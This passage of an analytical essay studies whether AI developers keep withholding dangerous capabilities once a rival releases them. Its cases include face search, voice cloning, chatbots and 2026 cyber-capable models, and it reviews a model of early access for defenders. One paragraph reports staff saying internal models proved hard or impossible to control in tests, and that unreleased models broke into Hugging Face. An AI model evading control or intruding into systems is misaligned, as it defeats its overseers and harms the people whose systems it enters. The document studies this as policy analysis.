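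OpenAI had slowed the release to do more safety testing. Two days after confirming the rating, and less than four weeks after its first warning, it began to release the model as GPT-6 Astra, saying in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it had significantly strengthened its protections. A limited set of organisations got the model first and paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers.

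| Date in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| February | | Starts Trusted Access for Cyber |
| 7 April | Gives Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations | |
| 14 April | | Offers GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted defenders |
| Late April | | Releases GPT-5.5 with guardrails |
| 7 May | | Begins limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber |
| 2 June | Adds about 150 organisations | |
| 9 June | Releases Fable 5, restricts Mythos 5 | |
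| 12 June | Suspends both on government orders | |
| 26 June | Restores Mythos 5 for over 100 US institutions | Gives a new model a limited release |
| 1 July | Restores Fable 5 worldwide | |
| Early September | Loosens some filters | Releases Astra, restricts its strongest hacking abilities |

While OpenAI was preparing to release Astra, Anthropic updated Fable and Mythos so that they set off the filters less often. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that some users would see roughly 60 per cent fewer interruptions over cybersecurity, and that medical and biological questions would cause 85 per cent fewer. Customers had complained about refusals, and both companies hoped to go public soon. Treating release as a yes-or-no decision would miss this kind of change, because a developer can loosen its filters a little with each version and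 still say accurately that it withholds the unfiltered model. It can also tighten them, as Anthropic did in June.

The arrival of an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview is harder to date. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tests, as the UK's AI Security Institute found in July, a match for Mythos Preview would have appeared between August and November. This estimate is projected from a general lag, and a jump as large as this one could take longer to copy. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027, and warned that they could release them without safeguards. The first company to do so would be the first defector in the stricter sense, because it would let anyone use the hacking ability itself.

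### Marketing and favoured partners

Some people suspected that Anthropic's warning was an advertisement. InfoQ (2026) describes a Reddit discussion in which commenters compared Mythos Preview with GPT-2. The closest reply is Graham's remark that Anthropic had never formally planned a general release of this version. This addresses the suspicion that the company staged a delay to build demand for a product it was about to sell to everyone, but Anthropic may also have welcomed the attention.

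The evidence since April makes the danger look real, regardless of the publicity. Partners found thousands of serious flaws, and OpenAI, which had no interest in promoting a competitor's model, treated similar abilities as a reason for restrictions. On the day of the announcement, Willison (2026) accepted the case for restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. The impression that Anthropic was six months or more ahead has held up less well.

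The complaint about unequal access is harder to dismiss. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and pointed out that selective access lets AI companies make money from dangerous capabilities while keeping those capabilities from attackers. Two of the launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, and competitors that Anthropic did not choose had to do the same work with weaker tools.

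Anthropic can cite its free credits, averaging about $2 million for each of the first 50 partners, and its $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software. It chose the second group of partners largely by how much damage an attack on them could do. For most, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a defensible way to ration access, and excluding Microsoft or Apple because they are rich would be strange. But Anthropic alone applied the test at first, and free credits are also a good way to win customers. An independent body could have chosen the partners, although it would probably have taken longer.

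### How long a head start should last

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, built a mathematical model of this kind of early access. A developer has a new AI model that would help both attackers and defenders. It can release the model to everyone at once, withhold it from everyone, or give it to defenders W weeks before the public. Attackers and defenders then race over each software flaw. The developer chooses the option with the highest payoff, knowing that each side will respond as well as it can:

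payoff = defenders' welfare − (cost of delay per week × weeks of delay)

Defenders' welfare is a negative number here, made up of the damage from attacks and the cost of the defenders' own work.

Defenders must find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and then wait about nine weeks for all users to install it. Attackers need only find the flaw and write a working exploit, or study the patch once it is out. If a step has a chance κ of succeeding each week, it takes 1/κ weeks on average. The average times below are for a single flaw, based on the paper's estimates of κ for Mythos Preview and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. They leave out the attackers' option of studying the patch.

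| Who has Mythos Preview | Defenders ship a patch after | Attackers have an exploit after |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
| Everybody | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Defenders only | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

Releasing the model to everyone speeds up both sides but doubles the attackers' lead, from about a week and a half to three weeks. Giving it only to defenders puts them ahead by a week and a half. Landolt and colleagues conclude that defenders benefit from having better tools than attackers, rather than from better tools as such. They also mention that Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before any public release, roughly ten times as many as with Opus 4.6.

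To test how much the answer depended on their estimates, the researchers varied them at random, 150 times for each of four steps up from one AI model to the next. Giving defenders early access was the developer's best choice in 80 to 95 per cent of these draws. The percentage was highest for the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, for which the median head start was 12 weeks. When two flaws had to be fixed at once, the best head start was 24 weeks, which made attacks about a fifth less frequent than immediate release did.

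These percentages rest on thin evidence. Nobody has measured the weekly chances of success. Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five security experts and estimate them from published test results and developers' own reports. The five simulated experts probably share the model's mistakes, so varying the numbers by how much they disagreed likely understates the uncertainty. The speed at which users install patches comes from industry data. No public figures exist for the cost of delay, so the researchers tried a range of values and picked one at which the choice of head start was not trivial. For Mythos Preview, early access remained the best option across the range of costs they examined.

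The developer in the model is also unusually public-spirited, counting all of the defenders' losses as its own, and it has no rivals. Attackers have only the older AI model until the developer releases the new one, and Landolt and colleagues leave competition between laboratories for later work. In reality, GPT-5.5 came out a little over two weeks into Mythos Preview's head start. Commey's model, in which attackers can find substitutes elsewhere, favoured early access less consistently, in 31 per cent of the combinations tested.

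The defenders Anthropic gave early access had nine weeks before Fable 5 launched. A 12-week head start would have ended on 30 June and a 24-week one on 22 September. But if Fable 5's filters work as described, they kept most of its hacking ability from the public, and the head start did not end with the June launch. *The Oracle's Gambit* does not account for such filters, so it is a better argument for early access in general than a guide to when Anthropic should have released Fable 5.

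### Models and findings that may stay private

By November some staff at both companies doubted that filters would be enough for the next models. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen sources and reported that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had proved difficult or even impossible to control in tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Some feared that executives would put profits first.

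OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", but also that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". There was evidence for the second point, because unreleased models had already broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

A rival's release should weaken the case for holding back a model more when the fear is misuse than when it is loss of control. If a competitor publishes an equally good hacking tool, criminals gain less from a second one. If a competitor releases a model that it can't control, a developer's own model becomes no easier to control, and the two together are presumably more dangerous than one. A developer that followed such a release with its own could not easily argue that it was adding little risk, though it could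 still release the model to protect its sales.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models, including those used internally, from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They said the public faced no immediate threat and that the weaknesses did not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the companies and the government had coordinated to calm fears after a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets.

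Anthropic had been more open in the summer. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, described new attacks in detail, but none of them affected systems in use. The difference between July and December therefore seems to reflect a judgment about harm, not necessarily a new norm of secrecy.

Competition puts less strain on this restriction than on the others, because publishing a way to break the internet's encryption would bring a company few customers and a great deal of blame. The greater threat is that someone else will find the same weaknesses. Two companies found them separately within months, and everyone else now knows from their statement that the weaknesses exist. Both companies are moving their systems to the newer standards by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than planned. They need to keep the findings secret only until enough other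 organisations have moved too, since publishing them would then do much less harm.

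## What the cases share and where they differ

In four of the six release histories, a developer that had withheld the capability released it within four months of the first developer's release. In the other two, Google and Meta still offer no general face search, and OpenAI and Microsoft sell voice cloning only with a recording of the speaker's consent.

| Capability | Who withheld it, and for how long | First defector | First follower | Follower's stated reason | Sanctions on the defector | December 2026 |
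|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face search | Google since 2011 or earlier, Facebook since 2017 | FindFace (2016), then Clearview AI and PimEyes, all small outsiders | None | None | Clearview: fines in Europe, lawsuits in the US | Small companies sell it, Google and Meta do not |
| Voice cloning | OpenAI, about three years; Microsoft, from January 2023 | ElevenLabs (January 2023), a start-up | Microsoft after 31 months, withdrawn within weeks; OpenAI after 35, for approved customers | OpenAI: businesses want a voice of their own | Bad press; the robocall fines fell on others | Start-ups sell instant copies, OpenAI and Microsoft require spoken consent |
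| Full-size GPT-2 | OpenAI, nine months | Two master's students (August 2019) | Grover's team after about a month, OpenAI after 11 weeks | Grover's team: other large models were already public | None known | Far stronger models are free to download |
| Image generators | OpenAI, under six months; Google, well over a year | Midjourney (July 2022), then Stability AI, both start-ups | OpenAI after 11 weeks | Better safety systems | Bad press over sexual images | On general sale, with limits on pictures of real people |
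| Chatbots | Google, about two years; Anthropic, about seven months | OpenAI (November 2022), a respected laboratory with little existing business | Anthropic after 15 weeks, Google after 16 | Anthropic: the gap to public systems had narrowed | A temporary ban in Italy | On general sale |
| Cyber-capable models | Anthropic, nine weeks with filters; still withheld without them | OpenAI (April 2026), a direct rival | Anthropic after almost seven weeks | Safeguards were now strong enough | None known; the US government suspended the follower's model | Filtered models on sale, less filtered ones for vetted users |

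Several entries depend on what counts as release. If release means publishing weights, OpenAI did not follow Stability AI in 2022, and no developer has intentionally broken restraint on cyber-capable models.

### How the explanations score

Each cell in the next table names the account that the evidence favours. "No test" means that the prediction never came into play.

| Capability | Timing | Stated reasons | Defector's standing | Effect of sanctions |
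|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face search | Unilateralist's curse (no wave followed) | Norm | Unclear | Norm |
| Voice cloning | Unilateralist's curse | Norm, or sincere fear of harm | Unclear | Norm |
| GPT-2 | Common cause | None of the four | Unclear | No test |
| Image generators | Common cause, then perhaps a race | Common cause | Unclear | No test |
| Chatbots | Race | Race | Race | No test |
| Cyber-capable models | Common cause or race | Common cause | Unclear | No test |

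In four cases the defector was an outsider with little business to lose and little standing among its peers. The norm, race and unilateralist accounts all fit this equally well, so the defector's standing is nearly useless for deciding between them.

Only two cases provide a test based on sanctions, which was supposed to be the best kind. Clearview and ElevenLabs both drew blame but kept growing, and the large companies still held back. This favours the norm account, because a company afraid only of losing business would have followed. But neither start-up was taking many customers from the large companies, so those companies would have had little reason to race.

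No case fits a norm cascade in Sunstein's full sense, in which people who keep to the old norm end up facing disapproval. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described academic language researchers' reaction to OpenAI's restraint on GPT-2 as largely negative. But he was writing the day after the announcement, six months before the students published their copy, so their release cannot have turned opinion against restraint. The best example of a norm giving way is a single research group, Grover's, which had withheld its largest model to avoid annoying colleagues and released it once others had published theirs.

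The norm account better explains why restraint over face search has lasted, though even there the evidence is mixed. Kashmir Hill, who has probably reported on the subject more than anyone, has described the companies' restraint in three different ways. In Harvard Gazette's *How facial recognition app poses threat to privacy, civil liberties* (2023), she describes an understanding among technology companies that nobody should build such a product. In The Markup's *Face Scanning and the Freedom to Be Stupid in Public* (2023), she adds that the technology had become accessible enough for "marginal characters" to build a powerful tool, which is the falling-costs account. SiliconANGLE (2023) quotes her book as saying that Facebook "could afford to bide its time until some other company broke through", which suggests that Facebook had a threshold for releasing, whether or not it also had scruples.

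From the start, Google held back partly to avoid sanctions. IAPP's *Schmidt* (2011) reports that Eric Schmidt worried that popularising face recognition might lead governments to pass broad laws with unintended consequences. According to ITPro's *Google keeping face recognition under wraps over privacy criticisms*, he also presented the delay as proof that Google had listened to its critics after Buzz, a social network that had exposed its users' contacts.

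The chatbot case looks most like a race, and no other case has comparable internal evidence. Falling costs explain GPT-2 at least as well as influence between developers does, since OpenAI had settled its plan before the copy came out and knew that several groups could build one. OpenAI's *GPT-2* (2019) gives other reasons for the final step, saying that it completed "a test case of a full staged release process" and that the company had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Both reasons fit a developer following its own schedule, but a developer that expected copies and wanted to look unhurried might have given the same ones.

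Three decisions remain impossible to classify. OpenAI let users edit photographs of faces four weeks after Stable Diffusion came out, and Anthropic released Fable 5 seven weeks after GPT-5.5. Both companies attributed their decisions to better safeguards, but both were also losing customers to a rival. The third decision was OpenAI's sale of custom voices. Its rival had been on the market for almost three years by then, so a sudden fear of losing business seems a less likely motive.

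When followers mentioned other developers at all, the reason they gave most clearly was marginal risk, as Grover's team did in 2019 and Anthropic did in 2023. None of the four accounts predicts this reason, because it doesn't require a change in what people tolerate or a loss of customers. It is also hard to check, because a developer that wants to release for commercial reasons can nearly always find a rival's system that makes its own look less dangerous.

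The written commitments help a little here, because OpenAI and Anthropic wrote them before the events they cover. Yet when the two companies released their cyber-capable models in 2026, they justified the launches by pointing to their own safeguards rather than a rival's conduct. Companies may understate competition when they launch a product. Or the commitments' conditions may never have been met, since each rival had safeguards and OpenAI never invoked its clause. That clause, which is close to a stated threshold of 1, has so far not produced a documented release.

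### What the differences suggest

Of the factors in the table, the size of the market a developer would lose by waiting best predicts how quickly it followed. ChatGPT threatened Google's search business, and GPT-5.5 was on sale to programmers who could not buy Mythos Preview, but Clearview took no business from Google.

Two comparisons that hold other factors constant make this more convincing. OpenAI and Google were both withholding image generators when Midjourney opened. DALL-E 2 was a product for OpenAI, which ended its waiting list after 11 weeks, while Google took well over a year to open its generator. Google also opened a chatbot within four months of ChatGPT's release while still keeping its image generator from general use. Google's separate worry about biased pictures may account for some of the difference.

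One forecast provides a test of this idea. *'Too dangerous'* (Allyn, 2023) argued from the recent history of chatbots that face search would follow the same course, and reported analysts' view that large companies would probably have to release it to stay competitive. Three years later none has, although Meta came close with a narrower feature. The analogy left out that ChatGPT was competing for Google's own users. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor quoted in the article, was struck that the large companies had stayed out "even when there's so much money to be made". But companies seem to feel less pressure to pursue new revenue than to protect revenue a rival is about to take.

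Whether the defector is a peer or an outsider matters less than the table suggests. Other developers followed OpenAI's two defections after 15 weeks and seven weeks. They followed two of the four outsiders just as quickly, and nobody followed Meta's BlenderBot 3, though Meta is one of the largest companies in the industry. The influential releases were all ones that people wanted to use.

Followers sometimes chose a different form of release from the first developer's. Open weights reduce the added risk of every later release more than a hosted service does, so they ought to be more likely to prompt other developers to release. In the GPT-2 case the followers published weights, as the students had. But OpenAI responded to Stable Diffusion's open weights by opening a filtered website to the public, perhaps more to earn money than out of caution. In 2025 Microsoft briefly published the weights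 of a voice cloner, although ElevenLabs had released its own as a hosted service.

Restraint lasted longest where a release harms identifiable people. Someone whose face or voice a stranger has copied can complain, sue or talk to a reporter. So can people whom Grok undressed in images, and no other large developer seems to have followed xAI in releasing that capability. By contrast, a thousand convincing fake articles harm nobody in particular. Hacking fits this pattern less well. A company that criminals break into is an identifiable victim, but it would struggle to show which model they used.

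The effect of having identifiable victims is difficult to separate from the effect of existing law, because Illinois protects faceprints and voiceprints in the same statute. A lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union told Canadian legislators that this law was the only way the group had been able to sue Clearview, according to openparliament.ca. Gizmodo's *Concerns Over Meta's Smart Glasses Have Reached the U.S. Senate* (2026) recounts that Meta also agreed, in a $5 billion settlement with the Federal Trade Commission in 2019, to obtain users' "affirmative express consent" before scanning their faces. At least part of Meta's seemingly voluntary restraint has therefore been a legal obligation since then.

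The law also constrains the companies that hold back more than the one that defects. Clearview has mostly ignored its European penalties and has not paid them, according to CADE's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping*. The Dutch regulator tried to get around this by threatening to fine companies that work with Clearview, according to Fortune's *Facial recognition firm Clearview fined €30.5 million* (2024). Google and Meta could not ignore a fine for long because they have offices and bank accounts in Europe.

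The consequences Clearview will face for defecting are still unsettled. Britain fined it £7.5 million in May 2022, but in December 2025 a tribunal gave it permission to take the case to the Court of Appeal, according to ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). MLex's *Clearview AI settlement in US privacy case vacated on appeal* (2026) reports that an American appeals court threw out the settlement of a privacy suit against the company in July 2026. The large companies therefore probably held back more because of the harm release would do to them than because of what they saw happen to Clearview. This weakens the two "norm" scores for sanctions in the table, or at least the one for face search.

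With six cases and five differences, almost any pattern can be explained in more than one way. With chatbots, a large market was under threat, a respected developer broke restraint first, the harm was spread across many people, and little existing law applied. Face search was the opposite in all four respects. Comparisons within one company or one capability are therefore better evidence than the contrast between these two extremes.

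### The cases nobody hears about

All six capabilities are well known partly because someone released them. If every developer capable of voice cloning had quietly withheld it, few people outside the laboratories would have heard of it.

The resulting bias can be large. Suppose restraint ends in 30 per cent of cases, and the public hears about 90 per cent of the cases in which it ends but only 20 per cent of those in which it holds. Known endings then make up 27 per cent of all cases and known successes 14 per cent, so restraint appears to end about two-thirds of the time. These rates are invented, and no better estimates are available.

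Counting developers instead of capabilities reduces the problem. The next table covers developers that were withholding a comparable capability when the first defector released its own, or that later said they had been. It leaves out older research prototypes such as Adobe's VoCo.

| Capability | Released in roughly the defector's form within a year | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Face search | | Google, Facebook |
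| Voice cloning | | OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI, Grover's team | Connor Leahy, NVIDIA |
| Image generators | OpenAI | Google |
| Chatbots | Google, Anthropic | |
| Cyber-capable models | Anthropic | |

Only six of the 14 holdouts followed the first release within a year, even though these capabilities became famous because somebody released them. Six in 14 also overstates the first release's influence, since OpenAI was already planning to release GPT-2 and widening access to DALL-E 2. But one follower is often enough to make a capability widely available, so the other holdouts' restraint may not make the public any safer.

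Some of these classifications are debatable. Leahy's model proved much weaker than GPT-2, and counting Anthropic as a follower in 2026 assumes that filtered access is what matters. Reclassifying either case would change the total by one.

In other cases, no developer has released the capability yet. Anthropic and OpenAI are keeping their methods for attacking widely used cryptography private, and employees of both doubt that the companies can safely release their strongest internal models. The record should include these cases but mark them as unfinished. Google's restraint over face search has lasted at least 15 years, whereas the cryptographic findings became public knowledge only this month. Counting both simply as "restraint held" would exaggerate how durable restraint is. Medical researchers face the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends, and they record how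 long each patient has survived so far.

The case of Meta's glasses should stay open. According to Virtual Reality News, the company called its face recognition feature "purely exploratory" after removing the code and has not announced it as a product since. That counts as restraint for now, but Meta could still release the feature at its next product launch.

Publicity also biases the choice between explanations. Companies race over capabilities with huge markets, and these capabilities also attract reporters, lawsuits and leaks. The prominence of ChatGPT may therefore make races look more common than they are, while small research groups such as Grover's, where a colleague's opinion can settle whether to release, get little attention.

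### What a better test would need

The most useful evidence would be a record of each developer's plans from before a rival's release. Public statements are a poor substitute. In March 2024, OpenAI presented itself as previewing Voice Engine and deciding whether to release it. But All Global News' *OpenAI Voice Cloning Tool* reports that the company had already trademarked the service and set prices, at $15 per million characters for standard voices, before postponing the launch at the last moment. The report is second-hand and would need confirmation from OpenAI's own records. If it is right, OpenAI was ready to follow ElevenLabs after about a year, and something other than the number of rivals stopped it. A dated memo could show whether that was the Biden robocall, a failed safety test or a more routine reason.

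Before OpenAI began selling custom voices in December 2025, it had said it intended to allow them while maintaining safety standards, The Decoder reported. That makes it less likely that the release was a sudden response to a late competitor, though it doesn't show when or why OpenAI formed the intention.

Researchers could collect such records as they happen instead of waiting for leaks. Every quarter, each developer would list the capabilities it is withholding and estimate the chance of releasing each within six months, first assuming that no rival releases it and then assuming that a named rival does. If the answers were 10 per cent and 40 per cent, the developer would be predicting, before anyone knew the outcome, that the rival's release would strongly influence its own decision. It would also record its reason for withholding the capability, the state of its safeguards, the cost of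 running the system and the customers it expected to lose. An outside body would have to keep the answers sealed, because sharing them between rivals could look like coordination. The evaluators who now have access inside Anthropic and OpenAI would be well suited to this, if the companies agreed.

In all six cases here, a rival released the capability, so they can't show how often holdouts would have released anyway. The list of cases also has to include capabilities that no rival released. Researchers could then compare how much more likely holdouts became to release after a rival's launch with the change over the same months for similar capabilities that no rival had released.

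They would also need many more cases. Suppose a holdout has a 20 per cent chance of releasing within a year if no rival does, and a 50 per cent chance if one does. By the standard formula, a study would need about 39 holdouts in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting even this large a difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The table above has 14, all in the same group, and some companies appear twice. Counting every withheld feature, not just whole products, would add cases quickly, but one company's decisions in the same year are not independent.

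Separating blame from lost business would still require reading the documents, because both could move a launch forward in the same week. Researchers should decide beforehand what would count as evidence for each. If a company reopens a decision when its sales staff report cancelled contracts, that points to lost business, whereas reopening it after a rival's hearing before a regulator goes well points to blame, particularly if no customers have left.
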